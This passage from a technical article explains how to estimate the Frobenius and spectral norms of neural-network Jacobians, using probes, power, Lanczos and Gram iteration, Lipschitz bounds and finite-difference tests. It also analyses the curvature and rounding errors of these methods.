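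Suppose a network with 1,000 classes has a Jacobian whose largest squared singular value is 90, and 100 others are 0.1 each, so the squared norm is 100 and $r$ is 1.23. Four plain Gaussian probes have an error of 64%. With the same number of products, Hutch++ can use a VJP and a JVP to find the dominant direction, a second VJP to measure the 90 along it, and a third to estimate the remaining 10. If the direction is nearly right, the final probe has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.4$, which is 1.4% of the total.

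Hutch++ uses some random vectors only to find directions and others only as probes. XTrace, which Epperly, Tropp and Webber published in 2024, uses every vector for both. It builds $Q$ from all the vectors except one, uses the excluded vector to probe the remainder, repeats this for each vector, and averages the results. Some linear algebra avoids redoing the network passes each time. The spread of the individual estimates also indicates the error. The same paper includes XNysTrace, a variant for matrices without negative eigenvalues, which include every $JJ^\top$.

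Both methods help most when the effective rank is low, which is where plain probes are least accurate. They suit a user who needs accurate norms for individual inputs of a network with too many outputs for the exact method. If the sensitivity is spread evenly over hundreds of directions, $Q$ captures little of it and plain probes are already accurate. For a dataset average, extra precision on each image is mostly wasted, because the same passes could cover more images.

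## Estimating the spectral norm by power iteration

The spectral norm depends on a single input direction, and a random probe in a high-dimensional space is usually almost orthogonal to it. Power iteration finds that direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $J$ and then by $J^\top$. Each round multiplies the component along the most sensitive direction by the largest factor, so that component eventually dominates.

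1. Draw a random input-space vector $v$ and scale it to length one.
2. Compute the JVP $Jv$, record its length as the current estimate, and scale it to length one to get $u$.
3. Compute the VJP $J^\top u$ and scale it to length one to get the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Steps 2 and 3 together replace $v$ with a rescaled $J^\top J v$, so the procedure is power iteration on $J^\top J$, the standard method for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are the squared singular values of $J$, and its eigenvectors are the principal input directions.

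In the two-by-three example with starting vector $v = (1, 0, 0)$, the first JVP is $(3, 2)$, and its length gives a first estimate of 3.606. The VJP then points along $(13, 12, 2)$, which is already close to the most sensitive direction, $(1, 1, 0)$. The next three estimates are 4.977, 4.997 and 4.9996, and the true norm is 5.

For a large network, the first estimate is far too low to use alone. The image classifier described earlier has a spectral norm of 5, but its first estimate would typically be about 0.026, because nearly all of a random input vector lies in directions that $J$ maps to zero. The first JVP removes those components, so they don't slow the later rounds. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, must be off during the measurement, or each product will use a different matrix.

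Power iteration saves work only when the network has many outputs. With ten classes, five rounds take ten Jacobian products, and ten backward passes are enough to compute the exact Jacobian.

### How fast the error shrinks

Write the starting vector as $\sum_i c_i v_i$, where the $v_i$ are the principal input directions. Apart from the rescaling, one round multiplies component $i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. After $t$ rounds, the next JVP therefore gives

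$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2\, \sigma_i^{4t+2}}{\sum_i c_i^2\, \sigma_i^{4t}} .$$

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, and the weights shift towards the largest one as $t$ grows. With only two singular values, let $\rho = \sigma_2/\sigma_1$ and $q = (c_2/c_1)^2$. Then

$$1 - \frac{\hat\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{q\,\rho^{4t}(1-\rho^2)}{1 + q\,\rho^{4t}} .$$

Once $q\rho^{4t}$ is small, the relative error of the norm is about half of $q(1-\rho^2)\rho^{4t}$, so each further round multiplies it by $\rho^4$. In the two-by-three example, $\rho^4 = 0.6^4 \approx 0.13$, which matches the ratios between the successive errors of 0.0228, 0.0030 and 0.0004 above.

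The table applies the formula to three made-up Jacobians, all with a norm of 10. The starting vector has equal weight on every direction listed and none elsewhere.

| Rounds | Values 10 and 1 | Values 10 and 9.9 | One value of 10, 999 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.106 | 9.950 | 9.001 |
| 1 | 9.9995 | 9.951 | 9.002 |
| 2 | 10.000 | 9.952 | 9.002 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 9.960 | 9.067 |
| 20 | 10.000 | 9.969 | 9.828 |
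| 30 | 10.000 | 9.977 | 9.997 |

One round is enough when the gap between the two largest singular values is wide. If they are 10 and 9.9, convergence is very slow, but this hardly matters because any mixture of the two directions gives an estimate between 9.9 and 10. The Jacobian with 999 singular values of 9 is a bigger problem because those 999 components together outweigh the largest one and keep the estimate near 9 for about ten rounds. Stopping there would make this network wrongly appear less sensitive than one with a true norm of 9.5 and a wide gap.

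A low effective rank rules this out. Since $\sum_i \sigma_i^4 \le \sigma_1^2 \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, the ratio $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$ is at most $r$, so $\rho^2 \le r - 1$. At $r = 1.2$, each round multiplies a small error by about 0.04 or less. Power iteration therefore converges fastest at low effective rank, which is also where single Gaussian probes give the noisiest estimates of the Frobenius norm.

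### Underestimates and stopping rules

Every estimate is the length of $Jv$ for some unit vector $v$, so none can exceed the spectral norm, apart from rounding. The estimates also never fall from one round to the next. With $v'$ as the new input vector,

$$\|Jv\| = u^\top J v \le \|J^\top u\| = u^\top J v' \le \|Jv'\| .$$

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) shows that a method meant to give an upper bound can return too low a value if it relies on power iteration. For one convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an earlier method of this kind returned 2.03, while the reference value, computed with 100 rounds of power iteration, was 2.05. Power iteration gives a lower bound, so the true norm is at least 2.05.

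A small change in the estimate between rounds doesn't show that it is close to the spectral norm. On the Jacobian with 999 singular values of 9, the estimate changes by 0.009% between the first and second rounds, so a rule that stops when the change is below, say, 0.1% would stop with an error of 10%. Checking how nearly $J^\top u$ is a multiple of $v$ doesn't help either. A small discrepancy proves that some singular value lies near the estimate, but that value may not be the largest, and in this example the estimate is near the 999 values of 9.

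Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use an error bound that takes the dimension into account. Let $R_k$ be the $k$-th estimate of the squared norm (the length of $J^\top J v$ for the current unit vector), let $n$ be the length of the vector being iterated, and let $\Delta_k = n(R_k - R_{k-1})$. The error of $R_k$ is then less than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_k + \sqrt{\Delta_k\,(4R_k + \Delta_k)}\right)$$

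with probability above $1 - \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.20$. Suppose one iterates in output space, where $n = 1{,}000$, on the same difficult Jacobian. After two rounds the estimate of the norm is 9.0 and the bound allows values up to 10.8, which correctly signals that more rounds are needed. A 20% assurance is weak, but independent starts improve it quickly. With 20 starts, the chance that the bound fails for all of them is about 1%, so one can take the largest of the 20 upper limits.

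For comparing models, it is simpler and often enough to run a fixed number of rounds on every image, then double that number on a subset and see whether the values change. Computing the exact $JJ^\top$ for a few images settles any remaining doubt. Tsuzuku and colleagues use only one round per training step to track the norms of weight matrices, because the weights change little between steps and the previous vector is a good starting point. This doesn't work across a dataset, where each image has its own Jacobian.

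### What Lanczos iteration gains

Power iteration discards every vector except the latest. Lanczos iteration uses all of them. For singular values, the standard version is the one that Golub and Kahan published in 1965. It starts from a random unit vector $v_1$ and computes

$$\alpha_j u_j = J v_j - \beta_{j-1} u_{j-1}, \qquad \beta_j v_{j+1} = J^\top u_j - \alpha_j v_j ,$$

with $\beta_0 = 0$ and with each $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ chosen to give the new vector length one. The estimate is the largest singular value of a small matrix with the $\alpha_j$ on its diagonal and the $\beta_j$ just to their right. A round still takes one JVP and one VJP. The result is at least as large as the power-iteration estimate from the same products, and it still can't exceed the true norm. In the two-by-three example, two rounds from $(1, 0, 0)$ give exactly 5, while power iteration gives 4.992 from the same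 four products.

Lanczos iteration improves most on power iteration when the leading singular values are close. Let $\gamma = \sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2 - 1$. Each round of power iteration shrinks the unwanted components, relative to the wanted one, by a factor of at least $1 + \gamma$. For Lanczos iteration, the standard analysis with Chebyshev polynomials gives a factor of about $(\sqrt{\gamma} + \sqrt{1+\gamma})^2$ per round, apart from an overall factor of two. With $\sigma_2/\sigma_1 = 0.99$, shrinking the unwanted components a thousandfold takes 344 rounds of power iteration or 27 of Lanczos. For small gaps, the number of rounds grows as $1/\gamma$ for power iteration and $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ for Lanczos.

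Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors less orthogonal. This mainly produces spurious copies of the large singular values, which do not affect the maximum. Storing the vectors and orthogonalizing each new one against them prevents this. For 27 rounds on an ImageNet-sized input, storing the input-side vectors takes 16 MB per image. SciPy's `svds` runs a method of this family when given functions that compute $Jv$ and $J^\top u$.

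### Iterating JVPs alone

If a program feeds $Jv$ straight back in as the next $v$, without the VJP, it runs power iteration on $J$ itself. That procedure looks for the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, which can be far smaller than the largest singular value. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix with rows $(0, 100)$ and $(0, 0)$ has spectral norm 100, since it maps $(0, 1)$ to $(100, 0)$. Starting from $(0.6, 0.8)$, the first JVP is $(80, 0)$, which rescales to $(1, 0)$. The next JVP is $(0, 0)$, so the estimate is zero. That estimate would look suspicious, but for the matrix with rows $(1, 100)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ the estimates settle at 1, which looks plausible even though the norm is again about 100.

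Alpay, Kilictas and Alakkad (2025) give pseudocode of exactly this form for Jacobian power iteration in *Temporal Anchoring in Deepening Embedding Spaces*. They propose it for attention heads, the transformer components that combine information from different positions, as part of a test of whether a layer is contractive, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer together. An estimate that is too low can make a strongly expanding layer pass this test. The mistake is probably an oversight, because their routine for weight matrices, just above it, does multiply by the transpose.

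In an ordinary classifier the error shows up immediately, because the program expects an input of length $d$ and receives an output vector of length $C$. It goes unnoticed in components whose input and output have the same size, such as attention layers and image denoisers. Testing the code on a function with a symmetric Jacobian, such as the softmax, won't expose the error either, because the largest singular value of a symmetric matrix equals its largest absolute eigenvalue. A linear layer with rows $(0, 100)$ and $(0, 0)$ is a better test.

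### Estimates without the transpose

Often the user's code doesn't implement the transpose, but automatic differentiation can supply it. Tsuzuku and colleagues differentiate $\tfrac12\|Jv\|^2$ with respect to $v$, which gives $J^\top J v$ without a hand-written transpose of each layer. This still uses reverse mode. When only JVPs are available, there are three other options.

If $d$ is small, $d$ JVPs with one-hot vectors give the exact Jacobian. For larger inputs, one can reuse the Gaussian input-side probes from the previous section. If the $k$ resulting JVPs are the columns of a matrix $Y$, the largest singular value of $Y/\sqrt{k}$ estimates the spectral norm, because the expected value of $YY^\top/k$ is $JJ^\top$. The sum of the squared entries of $Y$, divided by $k$, is the Hutchinson estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, so the same probes give estimates of both norms. For the matrix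 with rows $(0, 100)$ and $(0, 0)$, the method returns 100 times the root mean square of $k$ standard normal numbers, which approaches 100 as $k$ grows.

This estimate can be too high, unlike the one from power iteration. If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, random-matrix theory predicts an estimate of roughly $1 + \sqrt{m/k}$ times the true norm when $m$ and $k$ are large. With 100 sensitive directions and 400 probes, the estimate is about 50% too high. An accurate estimate needs many more probes than there are sensitive directions.

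Random search uses less memory. It keeps a vector $v$ together with $Jv$. At each step it draws a random direction $g$, computes $Jg$, and replaces $v$ with the combination of $v$ and $g$ that $J$ stretches most. Finding that combination means solving a two-by-two eigenvalue problem, which needs no further JVP. The estimate never falls and never exceeds the norm, but it converges slowly. For a rank-one Jacobian, the squared sine of the angle between $v$ and the sensitive direction shrinks by an average fraction of only $1/(d-1)$ per step. An accurate estimate therefore takes more than $d$ JVPs, while $d$ are enough to compute the whole Jacobian.

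### From one input to the Lipschitz constant

All these methods measure the norm at one input. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is, for a differentiable network on a convex domain, the largest spectral norm anywhere in that domain. Nobody can check every input, so researchers usually bound $L$ from both sides:

$$\max_{x \in S} \|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \prod_{l} \|W_l\|_2 .$$

The lower bound is the largest norm over a sample $S$ of inputs. The upper bound comes from the chain rule. In a network with weight matrices $W_l$ and ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices of zeros and ones between them. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues list the rules for other structures. For example, when a network adds the outputs of two branches, the bound for the sum is the sum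 of their bounds. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner part, so its bound is the inner part's bound plus one. Standard attention layers have no finite bound over unrestricted inputs.

The product of the layers' norms can be much too large because it equals the true norm only when every layer's most sensitive direction lines up with the next layer's. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined norm is 1, but the product of their norms is 100.

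Guaranteeing that a prediction is robust requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that if the margin (the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit) is $M$, no perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change a correct prediction. This still holds when an upper bound replaces $L$, but it may fail with a sample maximum. A training penalty on the Jacobian doesn't give this guarantee either because, as Anil and colleagues point out, it constrains the network only locally.

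Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, define an "empirical Lipschitz constant" as the root mean square of the spectral norms over the training data. It can't exceed the sample maximum, so it is also a lower bound on $L$, but the two values aren't directly comparable.

### How far apart the bounds lie

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured both bounds for networks from toy size up to ImageNet classifiers. Their toy case has two inputs, so they could also search the domain directly. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping clusters and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 points correctly.

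| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest norm at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest norm at a million points covering the square | 144.2 |
| Product of layer norms | 389.1 |

The sample maximum is 6% below the result of the dense search, and the product is 2.7 times as large. So few points are enough to get this close to the maximum because the norm peaks near the boundaries between classes, and training points lie close to those boundaries.

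For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude, where the maximum is taken over 200,000 ImageNet images. Even before training, the product was on the order of $10^{27}$. No single layer has to be extremely loose to produce such a large gap, since a factor of 6.3 per layer compounds to $10^{40}$ over 50 layers.

Khromov and Singh conclude that the sample maximum reflects the network's behaviour far better than the product does. They looked for larger norms among averages of pairs drawn from the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest norms. For ResNet-18, the distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. Adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 images barely raised the maximum for some small convolutional networks and lowered it for others. This is good evidence about inputs near the data, but neither search tried to maximize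 the norm, so much larger values could exist elsewhere in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

The two bounds can also trend in opposite directions. In untrained fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers, Khromov and Singh found that the product rose roughly as depth to the power 0.3, while the sample maximum fell roughly as depth to the power −2.5. The product would therefore make the deeper networks seem more sensitive, even though they are much less sensitive at the data.

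The sample maximum also depends on how it is measured. For a trained ResNet-18, Khromov and Singh drew 1,000 random subsets of each size from the ImageNet training set.

| Images in the subset | Average maximum | Standard deviation | Below the full-set value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 23.7 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 23.5 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 21.2 | 10.5% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 16.9 | 5.9% |

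They call the variance from this subsampling minimal, which seems to understate it. At 200,000 images the standard deviation is 8.5% of the average, enough to reverse a close comparison if the two models are evaluated on different images. Using the same images for both removes some of this noise. The shrinking gap to the full-set value also doesn't show that the maximum is levelling off, because the maximum over a subset must approach that value as the subset grows to include the whole dataset.

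They estimate that one measurement over the full ImageNet training set takes almost as much computation as training the network. That estimate may be too low, because computing the roughly 1.2 million Jacobians row by row would take 1.2 billion backward passes, about ten times as many as a conventional training run. Their appendix describes a power method for batches of Jacobian matrices, which speeds up finding the norm but not computing the matrices. If 20 iterations are enough, power iteration with JVPs and VJPs would take 40 products per image instead of 1,000 backward passes, or about 48 million products in total.

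### Gram iteration for single layers

The upper bound requires the norm of each layer, and an underestimate in any layer can invalidate it. Delattre and colleagues avoid the problem with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the matrix $G^{(1)} = G$ and repeatedly multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose:

$$G^{(t+1)} = G^{(t)\top} G^{(t)}, \qquad \left\|G^{(t)}\right\|_F^{2^{1-t}} = \left(\sum_i \sigma_i^{2^t}\right)^{1/2^t} \ge \sigma_1 .$$

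Each multiplication squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the sum. In practice, the program rescales the matrix at each step to avoid overflow and undoes the scaling at the end. For the two-by-three example, the successive bounds are 5.831, 5.155, 5.010 and 5.0001. For the Jacobian with 999 singular values of 9, where the power iteration estimate stayed near 9 for ten rounds, the bound reaches 10.0001 after six multiplications.

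On 100 random matrices of size 2,000 by 1,000, power iteration took more than 2,000 rounds to converge fully, and up to 5,000 in some runs. Gram iteration always took fewer than 15. These counts exaggerate the difference in work, because the first Gram multiplication takes about two billion scalar multiplications, about the same as 500 rounds of power iteration. Gram iteration was still faster when timed at equal precision, plausibly because graphics processors handle large matrix products efficiently. Most sensitivity measurements also need much less precision than full numerical convergence provides.

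Gram iteration needs the matrix itself, so it can't replace power iteration on a Jacobian that is available only through JVPs and VJPs. A convolutional layer's full matrix is enormous, but if the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits the matrix into many small blocks. The layer's norm is the largest of the blocks' norms, and Gram iteration can process all the blocks in parallel. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, which makes the result an approximation. In the ResNet-18 test, this approximation was above the reference value for every convolutional layer.

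Errors in the layer norms multiply, so an overestimate of 2% per layer becomes a factor of about 20 over 150 layers. For ResNet-18, the network bound from Gram iteration was 1.47 times the bound from 100 rounds of power iteration per layer, and it took 0.04 seconds instead of 0.71. A cruder method also took 0.04 seconds, but its bound was 30 billion times the power iteration bound. For ResNet-50, the Gram iteration bound was 1.68 times the power iteration bound, which is negligible beside a gap of 40 orders of magnitude. Even exact layer norms would leave that gap almost unchanged, because it comes from multiplying the norms together.

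## Perturbation tests that need only forward passes

The methods so far multiply vectors by the exact Jacobian, so they need software that can differentiate the network. A perturbation test needs only the network's outputs:

1. Run the network on $x$ and record the logits.
2. Draw $v$ with $d$ independent standard normal components and run the network on $x + \sigma v$, where $\sigma$ is small.
3. Divide the squared length of the change in the logits by $\sigma^2$.
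4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $k$ draws and average.

The average is close to $\|J\|_F^2$ if the noise is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly and large enough for the response to exceed rounding error. In low-precision arithmetic there may be no such noise level.

The test works on a model behind an interface that returns only scores, or on a compiled model without derivative code. It saves a modest amount of computation, because $k$ draws take $k + 1$ forward passes, while $k$ JVPs take about as much computation as $2k$ forward passes. Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, cite a billion-parameter generative model in which finite differences were about twice as fast as JVPs, which is consistent with this count. Saving memory is a weaker reason to use the test, because exact JVPs can also be computed with less memory. Asandei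 and Radu (2026), in *Efficient JPEG Restoration in the Wavelet Domain via Mean Flows*, cut the memory for training with a loss that contains a JVP from 15.75 to 6.16 GiB by computing the exact JVP one network segment at a time.

### The leading error term

Let $H_i$ be the Hessian of logit $i$, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input. A Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x + \sigma v) - f(x) = \sigma Jv + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 q(v) + \tfrac{1}{6}\sigma^3 c(v) + \dots$$

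where $q_i(v) = v^\top H_i v$ and $c(v)$ collects the third derivatives. Squaring and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives

$$S = \|Jv\|^2 + \sigma\,(Jv)\cdot q(v) + \sigma^2\left(\tfrac14\|q(v)\|^2 + \tfrac13 (Jv)\cdot c(v)\right) + \dots$$

The mean of $\|Jv\|^2$ is $\|J\|_F^2$, by the noise formula. The term proportional to $\sigma$ changes sign when $v$ does, and $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, so its mean is zero. For a smooth network this leaves

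$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \|J\|_F^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i \left[\tfrac14 (\mathrm{tr}\,H_i)^2 + \tfrac12 \|H_i\|_F^2 + \nabla z_i \cdot \nabla(\mathrm{tr}\,H_i)\right] + O(\sigma^4).$$

In the two-by-three example, each Hessian has a single nonzero entry, equal to 2, and the third derivatives are zero. The sum is $2 \times (1 + 2) = 6$, so the expected result is exactly $34 + 6\sigma^2$. This is 34.06 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 40 for $\sigma = 1$.

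### Forward or central differences

A central difference replaces the clean run with a run on $x - \sigma v$ and divides the squared output change by $4\sigma^2$. For a single derivative, it is clearly more accurate than a forward difference, whose truncation error is proportional to the step (*Tools for Scientific Computing*, 2021). By the expansion above, the central difference's error is proportional to the square of the step.

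When squared responses are averaged, the forward and central differences both have an error proportional to $\sigma^2$. In the example, with $v = (1, 1, 0)$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the exact $\|Jv\|^2$ is 50. The forward difference gives 52.02 for $v$ and 48.02 for $-v$, which average to 50.02, while the central difference gives exactly 50.

The central version still helps because it removes both terms that contain only the Hessian, leaving $\nabla z_i \cdot \nabla(\mathrm{tr}\,H_i)$. This matters most when there are many inputs, because the trace adds up a second derivative for every input. For example, if a classifier has 150,528 inputs, 1,000 logits and a Jacobian Frobenius norm of 10 spread evenly over the entries, a typical derivative of one logit with respect to one pixel is about 0.0008. If every second derivative with respect to a single pixel is 0.0001, moving a pixel across its whole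 range changes the derivative with respect to it by only about an eighth, but the trace is 15. The Hessian-only terms then make the forward estimate of the squared norm 5.7% too high with noise of 0.01, and nearly seven times the true value with noise of 0.1.

With one draw per image, the forward and central versions both take two passes, so the central version needs an extra pass only if the clean logits are already available. With many draws per image, the forward version reuses the clean pass, so it gets nearly twice as many draws from the same number of passes and has less probe noise.

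### The remainder in Scarvelis and Solomon's theorem

Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, use forward differences in a training penalty. They want to penalize the Jacobian's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which favours Jacobians with few sensitive directions. They prove that for a network split into two parts, one can instead penalize half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the two parts' Jacobians. They estimate each norm by adding noise to that part's input and measuring the change in its output. With one noise draw, this takes one extra pass through each part. It also avoids forming the exact Jacobian, which would occupy nearly 40 TB for a denoiser of 1024-by-1024 colour pictures.

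Their Theorem 3.2 states that for a continuously differentiable $f$ and noise $\epsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ per component,

$$\sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x + \epsilon) - f(x)\|^2 + O(\sigma^2).$$

The remainder is of the same order as the left-hand side, so after division by $\sigma^2$ the error is bounded but need not shrink as the noise does. The equation would still hold with $2\|J\|_F^2$ or zero in place of $\|J\|_F^2$, so it doesn't justify the estimator.

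The proof is better than the theorem. It reaches a remainder of order $\|\epsilon\|^3$ and then weakens it to $\|\epsilon\|^2$. Keeping the third power gives an error of order $\sigma$ after the division. However, the proof also assumes that the Taylor remainder is quadratic, which doesn't follow from a continuous first derivative. The function $x + x\sqrt{|x|}$ has one, but at zero the error of the divided estimate shrinks only as $\sqrt{\sigma}$. Correct versions are:

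| Assumption on $f$ | Remainder in the theorem | Error after dividing by $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous first derivatives, finite Lipschitz constant | $o(\sigma^2)$ | Tends to zero at no fixed rate |
| Continuous, bounded second derivatives | $O(\sigma^3)$ | $O(\sigma)$ |
| Continuous, bounded third derivatives | $O(\sigma^4)$ | $O(\sigma^2)$ |

The correction doesn't change the method or its results. On a two-input problem with a known solution, training with ten draws per step was about as accurate as training with the exact penalty, and a run took about 45 minutes instead of 2 hours. The image denoiser used a single draw per step. Success in training isn't evidence that one draw estimates the Jacobian norm at a single image well, as with the penalty of Hoffman and colleagues.

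### Curvature error against rounding error

Making $\sigma$ smaller reduces the curvature error but also shrinks the output change, which makes it harder to represent accurately. Near 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000001 apart. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, they are 0.0625 apart.

Suppose a ten-class network has a Jacobian with a Frobenius norm of 1, and all its logits are near 10. Noise of 0.01 then changes a typical logit by about 0.003. In 32-bit arithmetic, this change is over 3,000 times the spacing between representable values. In bfloat16 it is only a twentieth of the spacing, so most logits don't change. If the logits fall at random positions between representable values, about two-thirds of the noise draws give an estimate of exactly zero. In the rest, at least one logit jumps by a full 0.0625, so the estimated squared norm is at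 least 39 instead of about 1. The average over many draws is about 16. A user with only a few draws might conclude that the network is completely insensitive, or far too sensitive.

Mikulski and Uhl model the error of a single central-difference derivative with step $h$ as

$$E(h) \approx a\,h^2 + b\,\frac{\varepsilon_m}{h},$$

where $\varepsilon_m$ is the gap between 1 and the next representable number. The best step is proportional to $\varepsilon_m^{1/3}$, with a factor that depends on the function. The cube root itself is 0.000006 for 64-bit numbers, 0.005 for 32-bit numbers and 0.2 for bfloat16. On a randomly initialized network they found the expected V-shaped error curves. In bfloat16 the best step was about 0.3, comparable to the whole input domain, and they concluded that the format has no usable window.

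Granziol and Juarev (2026) are less pessimistic in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They take differences of gradients with respect to the weights in language models with up to 100 billion parameters, and put the bfloat16 error at around 0.01 for a step of about 0.1. The two results are compatible because a step of 0.1 spread across billions of weights changes each one very little, while a step of 0.3 is very large in a problem with two or three inputs.

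For a squared norm averaged over many draws, the balance is slightly different. If each of the $C$ logits has an independent rounding error with standard deviation $\eta$ in each run, the forward estimate is too high by about

$$a\sigma^2 + \frac{2C\eta^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } \sigma = \left(\frac{2C\eta^2}{a}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The table uses made-up values for a network with 1,000 logits and a true squared norm of 100. The curvature coefficient $a$ is 10,000. Because errors accumulate across layers, $\eta$ is 0.00001, about ten times the gap between adjacent 32-bit values for a logit near 10.

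| $\sigma$ | Added by rounding | Added by curvature | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.000001 | 2,100 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0.0001 | 120 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 100.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 1 | 101.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 100 | 200 |

Any $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.01 gives the squared norm to within about 1%. In bfloat16, if the final logits are near 10, rounding them alone gives an $\eta$ of 0.018. The best $\sigma$ is then 0.09, and the two errors add up to 161, which is larger than the squared norm itself.

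Rounding the input can also erase the perturbation. Bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart, so noise of 0.001 would leave about 95% of the pixels in that range unchanged. Saving the noisy picture as an 8-bit image file has nearly the same effect.

### Small per pixel, long overall

A noise vector with standard deviation $\sigma$ per component has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For 150,528 inputs and $\sigma = 0.01$, the length is $0.01 \times 388 \approx 3.9$. Each pixel changes by only 1% of its range, but the input as a whole moves 3.9 units, and the linear approximation may not hold over that distance.

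A total step length of 0.001, though natural for functions of one variable, is too small. In the classifier with 1,000 logits and a Frobenius norm of 10, a random step of that length changes a typical logit by about 0.0000008, less than the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10. Researchers should therefore specify whether their step size is the noise per input coordinate or the length of the whole perturbation, since the two differ by a factor of 388 for an ImageNet-sized input.

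### What a finite step measures at a kink

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Jacobian is constant within each linear region and jumps where a unit switches on or off. For a single unit $\max(0, x)$ at $x = -0.001$, the derivative is 0, but a forward difference with step 0.01 gives 0.9, and a central difference with the same step gives 0.45. Both results are nonzero because the step crosses the kink at 0 and the output does change, not because of numerical error.

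Large networks have so many kinks that practically every usable step crosses some. Suppose noise shifts the input of each ReLU unit by 1% of its typical size. If those inputs are roughly normally distributed around zero, about 0.3% of the units switch. In a network with 10 million units, counting every position in every layer, about 32,000 switch. The expected number of switches drops below one only when the shift is below about 0.00003%, which is only a few times the relative precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

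The finite difference is still an exact average of derivatives:

$$\frac{f(x + \sigma v) - f(x)}{\sigma} = \int_0^1 J(x + t\sigma v)\,v \; dt .$$

This holds for continuous piecewise-linear functions as well as smooth ones. The test therefore measures the Jacobian averaged along the path from $x$ to the noisy input. If only a small share of the units switch, the average is usually close to $J(x)$. Granziol and Juarev prove a similar identity for second derivatives that gives more weight to points near the centre of the step. Their theorem assumes continuous second derivatives, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

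The average is arguably more useful for measuring how a model responds to camera noise or compression. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is a straight line with a fast ripple. Its derivative at zero is 11, but moving to $x = 0.1$ changes the output by only 0.095. The ripple makes the derivative large but has little effect on the response to a change of realistic size. A finite step can also show more sensitivity than the derivative, by reaching just outside the flat neighbourhoods that Novak and colleagues found around training images.

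However, a finite-step value depends on $\sigma$, so measurements of two models at different noise levels aren't comparable unless both were taken in a range where $\sigma$ makes no difference. Kinks in the activation function can also cause problems when the test is used as a training penalty. Scarvelis and Solomon report, without giving numbers, that differentiable activations were crucial for accurate solutions, and they replaced the ReLUs in their denoiser with ELU, a smoother function.

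### Keeping randomness out of the difference

Anything random that differs between the two runs adds to the output change, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ magnifies it. If dropout alone changes the logits by a squared distance of 0.5, it adds 5,000 to the estimate at $\sigma = 0.01$. The usual remedy is to switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns dropout off and freezes the statistics used by batch normalization. The network can also be measured with dropout active by using the same dropout mask in both runs and averaging over several masks. A generative model that draws its own random numbers must use the same ones in both runs.

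Random cropping and other augmentation must come before the noise is added. The noisy pixels should not be clipped back to the allowed range, because clipping shrinks the perturbation of very dark and very bright pixels. Processing the clean and noisy inputs in batches of the same size also helps, since the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If a network routes inputs to different experts, its outputs can change abruptly even without randomness, as described in the section on transformers.

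A quick check is to run the same input twice; the difference between the outputs should be exactly zero. This check doesn't measure rounding error, because identical inputs usually produce identical rounding.

### Two estimates on the same models

In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian twice for the same networks, once with finite differences and once with JVPs and random-sign probes. The networks are world models, which predict the results of actions. These models encode images as short vectors and predict how those vectors change. The Jacobian runs from the input pixels through the encoder to the predicted trajectory. For each of four control tasks, the researchers compared a model trained on ordinary images with one trained on noisy images.

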